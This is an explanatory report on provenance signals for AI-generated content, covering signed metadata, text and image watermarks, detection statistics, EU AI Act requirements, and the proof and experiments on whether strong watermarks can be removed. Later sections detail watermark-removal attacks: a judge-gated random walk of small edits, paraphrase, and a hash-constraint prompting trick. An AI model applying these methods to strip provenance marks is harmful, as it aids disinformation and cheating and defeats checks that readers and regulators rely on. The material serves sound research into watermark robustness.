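# Output quality versus robustness in AI provenance signals

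## What provenance signals are and how quality and robustness are measured

A provenance signal is evidence, either in a piece of content or alongside it, that a given AI system produced that content. Newspapers, platforms, teachers and ordinary readers can use it to check where a text, picture, recording or video came from. Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative systems to mark their output so that machines can detect it, by means that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as the technology allows. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in June 2026, sets out concrete measures for meeting those four requirements. According to the European Commission, about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July.

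Robustness is hard to achieve without damaging the content. People compress, crop, translate and reword content for ordinary reasons, and a few do it to remove the signal. A logo across the middle of a photograph survives most edits, but it spoils the picture. It is harder to make a signal that nobody notices and that can still be detected after someone has changed the content without making it worse.

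### Four kinds of signal

The most widely adopted kind is signed metadata, a note in the file about where it came from. The main standard is Content Credentials, from an industry body called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Software that creates or edits a file writes a manifest, a set of statements about which program made the file and how it was edited, and signs it cryptographically. Verifying the signature shows who vouches for the statements and that they haven't been altered since signing. The manifest also contains a "hard binding", a cryptographic hash of the file's bytes. A hash is a short digest that changes completely if a single bit of the file changes, so a hard binding matches only the exact file and fails on any resized or recompressed copy. C2PA (2026) counted more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live applications in February 2026. IPTC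 (2026), a news-media standards body, interprets the EU Code's rule on signed metadata as one that only C2PA meets.

Metadata doesn't alter the picture or sound, so it doesn't affect quality, but it is easy to lose. A screenshot, for example, copies the pixels but not the manifest. Free-form text has no metadata, although version 2.3 of the C2PA standard provides a way to embed a manifest in plain text as a run of non-rendering characters. The standard also allows a "soft binding" alongside the hard one, which is a fingerprint or watermark that software computes from the content rather than the raw bytes. If someone strips the manifest but a copy remains in an online store, the soft binding can lead back to that copy. All the robustness then comes from the fingerprint or watermark.

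A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the content itself, which a detector finds, usually with a secret key. It is the only one of the four kinds of signal that alters the content, so it is the one with a real trade-off between quality and robustness. According to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), its particular strength is that it can survive the screenshots and re-recordings that strip metadata. Google's SynthID is a watermark. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes another, which accompanies signed metadata in the output of newer Claude models.

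Providers can also keep records. Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026), a law firm's guide, describes two methods. Logging records each act of generation. Fingerprinting reduces each output to a condensed descriptor and compares suspicious content with the stored descriptors, which can work even after somebody has altered the content. Neither method changes the output, but both require the provider to hold a growing archive of what its users have generated, which creates privacy problems. The Code treats both methods as optional extras. Experiments have to measure how well retrieval from stored outputs copes with rewording.

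The last group is detectors that work without any mark by looking for the style of AI output. Baker McKenzie's *United States AI Safety Institute Releases Its First Synthetic Content Guidance Report* lists them under "other characteristics", alongside metadata and watermarks. They need no cooperation from the provider and don't alter the output. But they rely entirely on differences between what models and people write or draw, and developers spend a great deal of money reducing those differences.

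Gleiss Lutz's *New EU Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) explains that the EU Code assumes no single technique can meet all four legal requirements. The Code therefore generally requires two layers, a watermark and signed metadata, but accepts a watermark alone for free-form text.

### Detection as a statistical test

A watermark detector can make two kinds of error. The false positive rate is the share of unmarked content that it flags, and the miss rate is the share of marked content that it fails to flag. The text watermark proposed in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) illustrates both rates with short calculations.

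A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. To add the watermark before the draw, a pseudorandom function splits the vocabulary into a green list containing a fraction g of the tokens and a red list containing the rest. The function takes the previous token as input, along with a secret key in the private version of the scheme. The generator then adds a constant δ to the score of every green token, which makes green tokens somewhat more likely to be drawn. Because the split depends on the previous token, the lists change from one position to the next.

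The detector does not need the model. It recomputes the lists from the text and the key, and counts. A writer who knows nothing of the lists will land on green a fraction g of the time, so for a text of T tokens with G green ones the statistic is

z = (G − gT) / √(T g (1 − g))

or, in words, the surplus of green tokens over the expected number, measured in standard deviations. Take a text of 200 words, treat each word as one token, and let half the vocabulary be green. Chance predicts 100 green words with a standard deviation of about 7.1. Suppose the marked text has 130. Now suppose someone replaces half the words with others picked without regard to colour: the 100 surviving words contribute 65 green ones and the 100 new words about 50.

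| Text | Green words | Expected by chance | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words, as generated | 130 | 100 | 4.2 |
| 200 words, half replaced | 115 | 100 | 2.1 |
| 800 words, as generated | 520 | 400 | 8.5 |
| 800 words, half replaced | 460 | 400 | 4.2 |

Kirchenbauer and colleagues put the threshold at z = 4, where chance alone would flag about 3 unmarked texts in 100,000. The reworded 200-word text scores well below that. Lowering the threshold to 2 would catch a little over half of such texts, but it would also flag about one unmarked text in 44, too many for a school or newspaper. Using longer texts works better, because z grows with the square root of T at a constant green rate. Four times as many words double the score, so an 800-word text with half its words replaced scores as well as an intact 200-word one.

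The table assumes that the replaced words form a block, which favours the watermark. When the replacements are scattered, a surviving word keeps its colour only if the word before it also survives. That happens for about a quarter of the positions, and z for the 200-word text drops to about 1.1. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), a follow-up study, describes the general version, in which a window of several preceding tokens determines the list. A longer window makes the lists harder for an outsider to work out from samples of marked text, but each edit then scrambles the colours of more of the words after it.

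With a small open model (OPT-1.3B), texts of about 200 tokens and half the vocabulary green, Kirchenbauer and colleagues missed 23.3% of marked texts at δ = 1, 1.6% at δ = 2 and 0.4% at δ = 5. They saw practically no false positives, but some 500 texts per setting are far too few to confirm the theoretical rate of 3 in 100,000. Repetition can raise the actual rate. A phrase that recurs in a human text gets the same colours each time, so one that happens to be mostly green can inflate the green count. Counting each repeated pair of tokens only once fixes this. The z-score also relies on a bell-curve approximation, which *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes yields more false positives than it should. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) instead uses the binomial distribution, which the green count follows exactly under the null hypothesis.

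Even so, a keyed test has an advantage over style detection. Its randomness comes from the key, not from the population of writers, so subject to those corrections, its false positive rate is the same for a novelist, a schoolchild and someone writing in a second language. A style detector has no such guarantee, and its error rate has to be measured for each group of people.

### Why a mark needs free choice

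Everything above assumes that the model has a choice of words, but often it has very little. The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka contrasts two prompts in *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works*. After "the capital of Germany is", a good model puts nearly all the probability on "Berlin", so a watermark that pushed it to another word would make it wrong. After "today's weather is cold and", the words "gray" and "overcast" are about equally good, so a secret rule can choose between them with little effect on quality.

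Entropy measures this freedom in bits. An even choice between two words has one bit of entropy, while a choice in which "Berlin" has a probability of 99.9% has about a hundredth of a bit. Raschka's short weather passage has seven places with two interchangeable words each, so it has 2⁷ = 128 equally good versions, or seven bits of entropy. This limits how low the error rates can go. If a watermark leaves all 128 versions equally likely on average over keys, and the detector never misses, then for a random key the detector must accept any particular version with a probability of at least 1 in 128. A person who happened to write the same passage unaided would therefore face at least that risk of a false positive. To reach 3 false positives in 100,000 with no misses, a text needs about 15 bits of entropy, however the watermark is designed.

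For the green-list scheme Kirchenbauer and colleagues proved a bound that shows the same dependence in detail. They measure freedom with a quantity S, the "spike entropy", which is smallest when one token has all the probability and approaches 1 when the probability spreads over many tokens. Writing α for e raised to the power δ, the expected number of green tokens is at least

T · S · gα / (1 + (α − 1)g)

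With g = 0.5 and δ = 2, the last factor is 0.88, so a model with complete freedom would produce at least 88% green tokens. For a model with no freedom, S is about 0.57 and the bound falls to 50%, the rate expected by chance. Their test texts had an average S of 0.807, for which the bound is 142 green tokens in 200, and the actual average was 159.5. When they set aside the quarter of texts with the lowest spike entropy, they detected the watermark in all the others. The misses came largely from passages that the model had memorised, or from rigid templates such as ice hockey results with dates and times.

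Short texts have the same shortage. The European Commission's *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza* (2025), the first draft of the EU Code, listed very short texts as an open problem because marking them would reduce their quality. The final Code sets the threshold at 200 tokens. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes texts below it as exempt, while another firm, Gleiss Lutz, describes a duty to watermark them under a less strict standard of reliability.

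Keyed sampling is a gentler type of watermark that also relies on free choice. Unlike the green-list scheme, it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and replaces only the random number generator used to pick each word. In the design that Raschka describes, a secret key and the four preceding words determine the random seed. As a simplified example, suppose the seed assigns each candidate word a number between 0 and 1, and the generator picks whichever of two equally likely words has the higher number. Over many keys, each word wins half the time, as it would without a watermark. But the winning word's number averages two thirds, compared with one half for an arbitrary word, so a detector with the key can recompute the numbers and check whether they are too high. "Berlin" wins whatever its number, so its average stays near one half and the position contributes almost nothing to detection.

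A mark is "distortion-free" if it leaves the distribution of outputs unchanged when averaged over the key. The averaging matters because a provider normally uses one key for a long time, and with that key the same context leads to the same choice each time.

### Marks in pixels and marks in the latent

Images have far more room for a hidden pattern than text does. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes marks that software adds after generation from marks that enter during generation. A mark added afterward is a faint change to the finished pixels, made by adding an array of small numbers the same size as the picture. Software can mark any picture this way, including a photograph.

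Marks made during generation rely on how image generators work. A diffusion model, the most common type, starts from random noise and removes it step by step to produce a picture. Many such models do this in a compressed internal representation and convert the result to pixels at the end. The starting noise and the internal representation are both called the latent. A provider can plant a keyed pattern, such as a set of rings, in the starting noise, and the model then generates the picture as usual. The detector estimates the starting noise from the finished picture and compares it with the pattern. Such a mark affects the picture's layout and objects as well as its fine grain. Cao and colleagues see this as a reason to expect better robustness, and they note that pixel marks are particularly vulnerable to geometric changes.

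Some marks also carry a message, such as an identifier for the model or the user. The embedder first adds redundancy to the message with an error-correcting code, so that a reader can recover it even if some bits are wrong. A mark's capacity is the largest number of bits per symbol it can carry and still be read reliably. Embedding a longer message generally makes the mark less tolerant of damage.

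The two designs also need different measures of quality. A pixel mark is added to an existing picture, so one can subtract the original from the marked version to see how much has changed. When the mark is in the starting noise, there is no unmarked original, so the only sensible comparison is between a set of marked pictures and a set of unmarked ones.

### Three senses of quality

Output quality can mean at least three things. Fidelity is how close an output is to a particular original, in squared error or in meaning. Realism is how closely the distribution of outputs matches that of ordinary outputs, regardless of any particular original. Response quality is how well an output answers its prompt, even if it is completely different from the original.

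Squared error can favour an edit that makes an image less realistic. Suppose a user asks an image model for a red bicycle on a gravel path, and somebody then edits the picture in one of two ways. One method smooths the gravel into an even grey. The other draws new gravel, equally sharp, with every stone in a different place. If the brightness of the gravel pixels varies around its average with variance σ², the smoothed version has a squared error of σ² per pixel. The version with new gravel has an error of 2σ², because the old and new stones vary independently and their variances add. The smoothed version has half the error but no longer looks like gravel. The new gravel looks much more realistic and still fully satisfies the user's request. Flipping the picture left to right produces an even greater mismatch, with a very large squared error but no loss of realism or response quality.

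A study's findings can therefore depend on which sense of quality it uses. Kirchenbauer and colleagues measured text quality by perplexity, which is how unpredictable the text is to a larger language model. Perplexity comes closest to measuring realism, but it does so imperfectly because predictable text scores well whether or not it is good. One of their watermarked passages, about the Bee Gees, scored 1.93, while the unmarked version scored 3.15 (lower is better). Perplexity also does not measure whether a statement is true or whether the text does what the prompt asked. Measured by perplexity, quality fell as they strengthened the watermark, but the loss nearly vanished when they used beam search, a method that compares several candidate continuations before choosing one.

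### Classes of change, and what an attacker knows

Robustness means little until one says against what. Three classes of change matter most here.

- Re-encoding compresses content and reconstructs it, with an ordinary codec such as JPEG or with a neural one. It aims at fidelity, and most of it happens without any thought of watermarks.
- Paraphrase rewords a text while keeping its meaning. Fidelity in meaning stays high and fidelity word for word does not.
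- Regeneration passes content through a generative model to obtain a fresh version of the same thing. It aims at realism, and the result may differ from the original in every detail.

These classes overlap. A neural codec that invents plausible texture at low bit rates is partly regenerating the content, and a language model that paraphrases is regenerating text. The EU Code also mixes the classes, according to the two law firms' summaries, which list recompression, cropping, mirroring, screenshots and paraphrase along with deliberate attempts at removal.

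Tests of robustness to deliberate attacks must also state what the attacker knows. Cao and colleagues follow the usual principle in cryptography and assume that the algorithm is public and only the key is secret. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider a 1,000-token text generated under a strict version of their scheme, which never uses a red token. An attacker who knows the lists and alters 200 tokens can create at most 400 red ones, which leaves z at about 6.3. An attacker without the key creates only about 200 red ones on average, and z stays near 19. Other attackers may be able to submit content to the detector and see the verdict. The EU Code makes this hard to prevent because it requires providers to offer detection to the public. Attackers also differ in the models they have. Kirchenbauer and colleagues assume that the attacker's model is much weaker than the watermarked one, because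 someone with an equally strong model could use it to write the text instead. The assumption is reasonable, but it leaves open how weak a model can be and still reword the text well.

Researchers distinguish weak watermarks, which only have to survive a stated set of changes, from strong ones, which have to resist every computationally bounded attacker who wants to keep the response's quality. Evaluating either kind requires specifying an acceptable false positive rate, a class of changes, the sense in which the changed content must be as good as before, and what the attacker knows and can run. The question is then whether a mark can be embedded with little loss of quality and still be one that the detector rarely misses after those changes.

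## The proof that strong watermarks can be removed

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that strong watermarks can be removed, provided that two assumptions about the attacker hold. The same argument covers text, images and any other kind of output. It applies however the watermark works, even if the provider keeps both the key and the detector secret.

### What the theorem rules out

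A weak watermark must at least remain detectable after someone copies and pastes the text. A more ambitious weak watermark might tolerate any edit to less than a certain fraction of the words, or any change that shifts each pixel only slightly. A strong watermark must remain detectable after any change that an attacker with limited computing power can make without making the result significantly worse than the original.

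Zhang and colleagues define "worse" using a quality function Q(x, y), which grades a response y to a prompt x from 0 to 1. The grade depends on the prompt, so an excellent sonnet scores badly as an answer to a question about tax. Q also has to apply to any response, including one that a person wrote. It doesn't compare a response with an earlier version, so two essays that argue opposite positions can get the same grade. In a talk called *The Impossibility of (Strong) Watermarking*, co-author Boaz Barak gives the example of a student who asks a chatbot for an essay and doesn't care which essay it is, as long as it gets an A.

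The formal definition of a watermarking scheme lets the provider use the model's internal workings to embed the mark. It also gives the detector the prompt as well as the response, though a teacher's or newspaper's detector would rarely have the prompt. Because the proof applies to schemes with these advantages, it also applies to schemes without them. The definition includes a false positive rate, ε_pos. For any prompt and any fixed response, the chance that a randomly drawn key makes the detector flag that response is at most ε_pos.

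An attacker receives a prompt x and a marked response y, and tries to produce a new response y′ such that

Detect(x, y′) = 0 and Q(x, y′) ≥ Q(x, y)

where 0 means that the detector finds no mark. Both conditions matter. Anyone can remove a mark by deleting the text, so the definition has to include quality. And low error rates alone are not enough. If a provider added the sentence "This text was generated by an AI model" to every response, its detector would almost never make a mistake on unaltered text, but a user could simply delete the sentence.

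### The two assumptions

The attacker in the theorem has two "oracles", a term from theoretical computer science for black boxes that each answer one kind of question.

The quality oracle returns the grade Q(x, y) for any response the attacker submits. Zhang and colleagues argue that such a judge is realistic because checking work is usually easier than producing it, though they don't prove this conjecture. If nothing else is available, the attacker can ask the watermarked model itself to grade responses. In a blog post, *Watermarking in the Sand*, Edelman, Zhang and Barak (2023) explain that the watermark can't interfere with this grading because it depends on the model having freedom to choose its output, and a yes-or-no verdict leaves almost none.

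The perturbation oracle takes a response and returns a randomly altered version, for example with a few words or a small patch of the image redrawn. Zhang and colleagues require two things of it:

- With a probability of at least ε_pert, the altered version is as good as the one it replaces. This probability can be low, as long as it isn't zero. The provider has a harder job, because its watermark must preserve quality nearly every time.
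- Repeated alterations can reach all the good responses. Imagine every response with a grade of at least q as a point in a network, with a link wherever one alteration can turn one response into another. The network has to be irreducible, meaning that a chain of links leads from any point to any other. It also has to be aperiodic, which excludes networks where the attacker can return to a point only at regular intervals, such as every second step.

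Zhang and colleagues assume only that the attacker can send prompts to the watermarked model and run much weaker models directly. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also gave their attacker a weaker model, but in Zhang and colleagues' attack the gap between the models doesn't protect the watermark, because the weaker model only has to suggest small changes and a separate judge rejects the bad ones.

### How the proof works

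The attack is a random walk through the network of good responses. The attacker first gives the marked response a grade, q₀, then alters the response and grades the result. If the new grade is at least q₀, the attacker keeps the new version and alters that one next. Otherwise, the attacker discards it and tries again from the previous version. After enough successful alterations, the attacker stops and uses the current version.

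The mark disappears because few good responses can carry it. The detector would flag any fixed response under at most a fraction ε_pos of keys, where ε_pos is the false positive rate. So if responses are drawn from any distribution independent of the key, the detector will flag at most a fraction ε_pos of them, averaged over keys. With a false positive rate of 3 in 100,000, marked responses therefore make up, on average, at most 3 in every 100,000 good ones. Almost all of the watermarked model's responses come from this subset.

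The walk starts inside the subset but doesn't stay there. By a standard theorem, the position of a random walk on an irreducible and aperiodic network approaches one fixed (stationary) distribution, wherever the walk began. Similarly, after enough shuffles, the order of a deck of cards no longer depends on its starting order. The stationary distribution depends on the alterations and the grades, neither of which depends on the key. The final response is therefore close to a draw made without the key, and the detector flags it with a probability of about ε_pos, as it would any unmarked text. Its grade is at least q₀ because the attacker rejected everything lower.

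The original's grade still influences where the walk ends, because it sets the floor q₀. Zhang and colleagues treat the final distribution as independent of the key, although the grade of a marked response could in principle depend on the key. This gap is small, because with n possible grades, the chance that the detector flags the final response is at most about n times the false positive rate ε_pos. With ten grades and a false positive rate of 3 in 100,000, that is 3 in 10,000.

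The simplest version of the theorem gives the attacker a success probability of about (1 − ε_pos)/2, where ε_pos is the false positive rate. If that rate is 10%, the probability is about 45%. The factor of one half arises because this version requires the network to be well connected only at quality levels above the median for marked models' output, so it guarantees nothing when the original response is below the median. If the network is also well connected at lower levels, the probability rises towards 1 − ε_pos, the most an attacker can count on. Both probabilities assume that the walk is long enough.

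### How long the walk takes

The number of steps needed to come within a distance ε_dist of the stationary distribution is called the mixing time. Zhang and colleagues use a standard bound on it:

mixing time ≤ O( 1/(1 − g) · log( 1/(π_min · ε_dist) ) )

Here π_min is the probability of the least likely response under the stationary distribution, and g comes from the matrix of probabilities of moving from each response to each other response in one step. The largest eigenvalue of this matrix is always 1, and g is the second largest in absolute value. The influence of the starting point shrinks by a factor of roughly g with each step, so it halves about every 7 steps if g is 0.9 and about every 700 steps if g is 0.999. The judge also rejects some of the attacker's alterations, so the total number of calls to the perturbation oracle is about the mixing time divided by ε_pert.

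Raschka's weather passage has seven places where either of two words would fit. If an attacker repeatedly picks one of these places at random and flips a coin to choose between its two words, g is 1 − 1/7, or about 0.86. A longer text with 200 such places has 2²⁰⁰ equally good versions, but g is still only 0.995. With ε_dist set to 0.01, and ignoring the constant that the O notation hides, the bound gives about 29,000 steps. The walk actually needs far fewer, since it takes about 1,200 steps on average to redraw every place at least once. The number of steps stays manageable because the bound depends on the logarithm of the number of good responses.

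The choices in this example are independent, which is rare in real writing. If a story mentions its main character forty times, changing the name in one place introduces a mistake, and a competent judge will reject it. To change the name everywhere, the attacker must either alter all forty mentions at once or accept a worse story along the way, which the rules of the walk forbid. Bottlenecks like this push g towards 1, and the mixing time can become very long even though the network is connected. The theorem takes the mixing time as given, so whether the attack is efficient depends on how high-quality texts and images connect to one another, which is an empirical question. Zhang and colleagues ran their own proof of concept, and *Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) later tested both assumptions and cast doubt on them.

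### Why a secret detector does not help

The attacker never consults the detector. The key affects the proof only through the false positive rate, which must be low for any usable detector. A provider could make the walk fail by flagging a large share of all good responses, but the detector would then also flag a large share of what people write.

Keeping the word lists secret protects a watermark against an attacker who wants to target it precisely. In the example from Kirchenbauer and colleagues, an attacker who knew the lists did far more damage with 200 edits than one who didn't. The random walk replaces words regardless of their colour until few of the original choices remain, so hiding the lists doesn't stop it.

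Keeping the detector private makes the attack take more computation. An attacker who can check the detector's result after each step can stop as soon as it changes. Without that access, the attacker has to estimate the mixing time and keep going until it has passed. The EU Code removes this obstacle by requiring providers to offer detection to the public.

### Prompts with one right answer

Some prompts have only one good response, such as a request to solve a set of linear equations and give the answer in a specified format. An attacker can't change that response without making it worse, so the perturbation oracle can't exist and the theorem doesn't apply. But the provider can't watermark the response either, because the model has no alternatives to choose from. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their assumption is reasonable wherever watermarking is feasible, because both require many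 good responses.

That step is less secure than the rest of the argument. A watermark needs many good responses to exist, but the attack also needs alterations that lead from one good response to another. For example, a prompt for a completed sudoku grid has about 6.7 × 10²¹ valid answers, or 72 bits of entropy, which is enough for a watermark. Changing any single cell breaks a rule, so an attacker who must keep the grid valid can't alter one cell at a time. Swapping two digits throughout the grid keeps it valid, but such swaps can reach only 362,880 grids from any starting point, and a watermark based on which cells hold matching digits would survive them all. An attacker who also reorders rows and columns could reach more grids, but this requires alterations suited to the content. Ordinary prose tolerates small changes much better than sudoku does, and computer code is somewhere in between.

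### The hash thought experiment

Zhang and colleagues use a thought experiment to explain why they expect better models to help the attacker. Suppose a prompt has N good responses. The attacker adds the condition that a hash of the response, read as a number up to 2²⁵⁶, must be smaller than 2²⁵⁶/N. Hash outputs are spread evenly, so each good response has a 1 in N chance of meeting the condition, and on average one does. A model that follows the instructions must return that response, which leaves it no freedom to embed a mark.

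The attacker doesn't know N but can find it by binary search, raising or lowering the guess depending on the result. For large N, exactly one response meets the condition about 37% of the time, and otherwise none or several do. The attacker may therefore need to repeat the request a few times, each time mixing a fresh random string (a "salt") into the hash. The idea comes from a 1985 result by Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani, who used random conditions to reduce a problem with many solutions to one with a single solution.

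Zhang and colleagues did not carry out this attack, and they noted in November 2023 that models could not evaluate even simple hash functions. Models that run code can now do so easily, but if there are 2²⁰⁰ good responses and the hash has no structure to exploit, a model would have to try about 2²⁰⁰ of them to find one that meets the condition. More realistically, each additional condition a model can satisfy leaves it fewer responses to choose from. If a very detailed prompt leaves fewer than about 15 bits of entropy, no watermark can combine a false positive rate of 3 in 100,000 with zero misses.

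Edelman and colleagues give other reasons to expect the balance to shift towards the attacker. Better models judge quality better and suggest better alterations, and models that handle images and sound extend both abilities beyond text, but none of this makes embedding a watermark easier. The weak point in this argument is the claim that checking a response is easier than producing one. This is plausible for a school essay, but less so for a long technical report whose errors take an expert days to find. The judge has to recognise quality up to the level of the model's own responses, and that level is rising too.

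### Paraphrase and the preservation of meaning

Zhang and colleagues allow the attacker to change what a response says, as long as its quality grade doesn't fall. They consider this the right threat model. Someone who wants a fake news picture of an event, for instance, cares whether it shows the event, not what the background details are. The proof also depends on this freedom. A watermark in a story could be hidden in the model's choice of characters' names and appearance, and Zhang and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to remove such a mark without changing those details.

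Sato, Takezawa and colleagues (2023) studied attackers who must preserve meaning. In *Embarrassingly Simple Text Watermarks*, they proved that no watermark can be perfect if it leaves the meaning of the text unchanged. The result requires a detector that almost never flags unmarked text, and it has an exception for tasks with many reasonable answers, such as essay writing. Zhang and colleagues point out that the attacker in this proof is unrealistically powerful, because it has unlimited time and can sample from the original unmarked model.

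Falahati and Golab (2025), in *Fragile by Design*, treat paraphrase as a game between someone embedding a watermark and someone trying to remove it. They prove a "no-go theorem", which states that under idealised conditions no watermark can be both robust and imperceptible. The conflict is clear with a perfect paraphraser, which keeps a text's meaning but draws new wording from all the normal ways of expressing it. The new wording does not depend on the watermark's key, so the watermark survives only if it affected the meaning.

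Zhang and colleagues report that, in earlier studies, real paraphrasers often left parts of the original wording intact or made the text worse. Falahati and Golab argue that even imperfect paraphrasers can easily break robustness. To compare schemes that fall short of the ideal, they propose a framework with two quantities, ε for robustness and δ for semantic distortion, or change in meaning. In this framework, a scheme can gain robustness by distorting the meaning by a measurable amount. Falahati and Golab also find that removing a watermark is often easier than embedding one that lasts.

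How much freedom of meaning does a paraphrase-proof mark need? *PASA* (2026), which proposes a watermark based on the meaning of the text, includes an exact formula. Suppose a function sorts all possible texts into K classes, and the watermark has to survive the replacement of a text by any other in the same class. If P(k) is the probability that the marked model's output falls in class k, and α is the highest acceptable false positive rate, the lowest achievable miss rate is

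Σ max(P(k) − α, 0)

summed over all K classes. The provider may adjust the probabilities P(k) to make the sum as small as possible, within a limit on how far the output may depart from the model's usual distribution.

If all K meanings are equally likely, the formula gives a miss rate of 1 − Kα, which falls to zero once K reaches 1/α. With α at 3 in 100,000 and 1,000 possible meanings, even the best watermark misses 97% of marked texts. Unequal probabilities can't lower the miss rate, because equal ones already give the smallest possible sum. With about 33,000 equally likely meanings, the miss rate can in principle be zero. That is again about 15 bits of entropy, but now all of it must come from the meaning. A request for a short story easily allows that much freedom, but a translation doesn't, because the source text fixes the meaning.

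A watermark can in principle survive every paraphrase and still be removed by the random walk, which can change the text's meaning. This difference matters when the attacker has to keep the content of what the model wrote. For example, a writer who has already published the first half of an AI-generated serial can reword the rest but can't easily rename the characters.

### Weak marks and attackers with few resources

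The random-walk theorem doesn't apply to weak watermarks, because their definition limits the changes an attacker may make. An attacker who can change at most a tenth of the words, for instance, has to stop the walk long before it mixes. Researchers have therefore been able to prove robustness to bounded changes, but this robustness has limits too. For example, *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (2025) proves that when a watermark is built on an error-correcting code and the encoded output is binary, it can't reliably survive an attacker who modifies more than half of the encoded bits.

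Zhang and colleagues see several uses for weak watermarks. They can help a company keep AI-generated text out of its training data, because the company mostly deals with people who have no reason to hide such text. They can also trace an exact copy back to its source or make cheating less convenient. The attack in the theorem is efficient in the theoretical sense, but it may still be too much trouble for many people. Zhang and colleagues describe a student with a week until a deadline who pays hundreds of dollars for a strong model to act as judge, though most students would find it cheaper to write the essay.

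They are pessimistic about stopping a determined attacker, and they suggest that in many cases of disinformation, verifying where content came from matters more than verifying whether AI made it. Signed metadata can help with verifying the source. Regulators face a similar limit. *Watermarking* (2026), a paper on how providers could demonstrate compliance with the EU's rules, accepts that the Code's combination of measures does not get around the impossibility theorem. It proposes that providers report how well detection works after named ordinary and adversarial changes, and notes that such tests can't establish resistance to every adaptive attack that preserves quality.

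## Experiments that test the assumptions of the removal proof

The removal theorem assumes that an attacker has a reliable judge of quality and can eventually reach any good response through small edits. Two groups have tested whether real attackers can meet these conditions, with opposite results. In 2023 Zhang and colleagues built a working version of their own attack and removed the watermarks they tried. In 2025 Harel-Canada and colleagues ran a larger test in which people checked the edited texts, and most of the watermarks survived.

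### The 2023 proof of concept

Zhang and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, the first 20 tokens of a news article and had it write the next 200. They tested three watermarks: the green-list scheme of Kirchenbauer and colleagues, a variant called Unigram that provably resists a limited number of edits, and a distortion-free scheme called EXP. They then used a weaker language model to rewrite the text a few words at a time. To decide whether to keep each edit, they used a reward model, which is trained on human preferences to score responses.

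| Watermark | Mean z before | Mean z after | GPT-4 preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 6.24 | 1.63 | −0.088 |
| Unigram | 8.21 | 1.46 | −0.081 |
| EXP | 3.54 | 0.75 | −0.068 |

The researchers made the walk long enough to bring the average z-score below 1.645, the threshold at which a detector flags 5% of unmarked texts. The average fell only just below it, to 1.63, so perhaps half of the green-list texts would still have been flagged. But a school could hardly use a detector that wrongly flags one honest student in twenty. At the stricter threshold of z = 4, a typical text would easily have gone undetected.

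The averages in the last column can hide some loss of quality. OpenAI's GPT-4, which took no part in the attack, compared each edited text with its original. A strong preference for the edited text counted as +1, a strong preference for the original as −1, and everything else as 0, so a slight preference for the original counted the same as no preference. The averages also cover only the texts that lost their watermark, so they exclude any damage from failed attempts.

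One control supports the claim that a weak attacker is enough to remove a watermark. Zhang and colleagues had the attacker's editing model write 40 of the news texts alone, and GPT-4 strongly preferred the watermarked version every time. The editing model could not have written texts of that quality without help, so the judge's rejections must have mattered.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a version of the attack on images, redrawing one small patch at a time. For Stable Signature, a watermark built into the image generator, the average p-value (the chance that an unmarked picture would score as high) rose from about 0.000006 to 0.059. For an older pixel watermark, it rose from about 0.00002 to 0.206. GPT-4 again slightly preferred the originals. They call these results preliminary because the model that redrew the patches was not much weaker than the ones that made the pictures. *Do Modern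 Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?* (2026), a comparison of image watermarks, still uses a version of the attack as a test.

### Tracing edited texts to their source

Harel-Canada and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B, a model ten times larger, and texts of about 650 words. Their prompts covered stories, essays and news articles at ten levels of detail, from "Write a 500-word story" to a paragraph that fixed the characters, the city and the ending. They generated three texts per prompt with each of three watermarks, for a total of 270. The watermarks were the green-list scheme; SIR, which chooses its lists based on the meaning of the preceding text; and Adaptive, which marks only the places where the model has plenty of choice. They attacked these texts with seven kinds of edit, ranging from single words to the whole document.

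Nobody can calculate the mixing time (the number of edits until the starting point no longer matters) for real text, because the matrix has a row for every possible response. Harel-Canada and colleagues therefore tested for mixing indirectly. They took two responses to the same prompt, edited one of them between 100 and 1,000 times, and asked a language model which of the two each sampled version came from. If the starting point no longer mattered, the model could only have guessed.

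Llama 3.1 70B passed 98.84% of the 4,555 tests. GPT-4o resolved 49 of the 53 failures, and o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, resolved the other four. Harel-Canada and colleagues then made the task harder by using 500 sentence-level edits and only the most detailed prompts, whose responses resemble each other most. Llama passed 41 of these 54 tests, GPT-4o passed 51, and o3-mini passed all 54.

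This is good evidence that the walks had not mixed. It is much weaker evidence that watermarks survive, because a text can keep traces of its origin after its watermark has become undetectable. For example, GPT-4o could not trace an essay on space exploration to its source after 108 sentence edits. Harel-Canada and colleagues remark that a human could easily have done so, because a passage about NASA's Artemis programme revealed the source. But that passage would not preserve a watermark that depends on exact word choice if every sentence in it had been reworded.

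Complete mixing guarantees that the watermark is gone, but the watermark can disappear much sooner. Suppose again that a text has 200 places where either of two words would fit and that each edit redraws one place at random. If its watermark starts at z = 6, the score falls below 4 after about 80 edits and reaches 1.6 after about 260. The text then still matches the original in about 127 of the 200 places, compared with 100, give or take 7, for an unrelated text. Someone with the original can see the connection, but a detector that has only the key can't.

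The same study supports this. Harel-Canada and colleagues traced every text they had edited sentence by sentence, yet in their removal tests this kind of edit removed the watermark about half the time.

### How reliable are automatic judges?

The evidence against the other assumption is stronger. To test it, Harel-Canada and colleagues generated watermarked responses to 100 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations and edited each up to 20 times. Several coauthors then compared 795 edited versions with their originals without knowing which was which. They preferred the original 441 times, called 341 ties and preferred the edited version only 13 times. If the edits had not reduced quality, the coauthors would have preferred each version about equally often.

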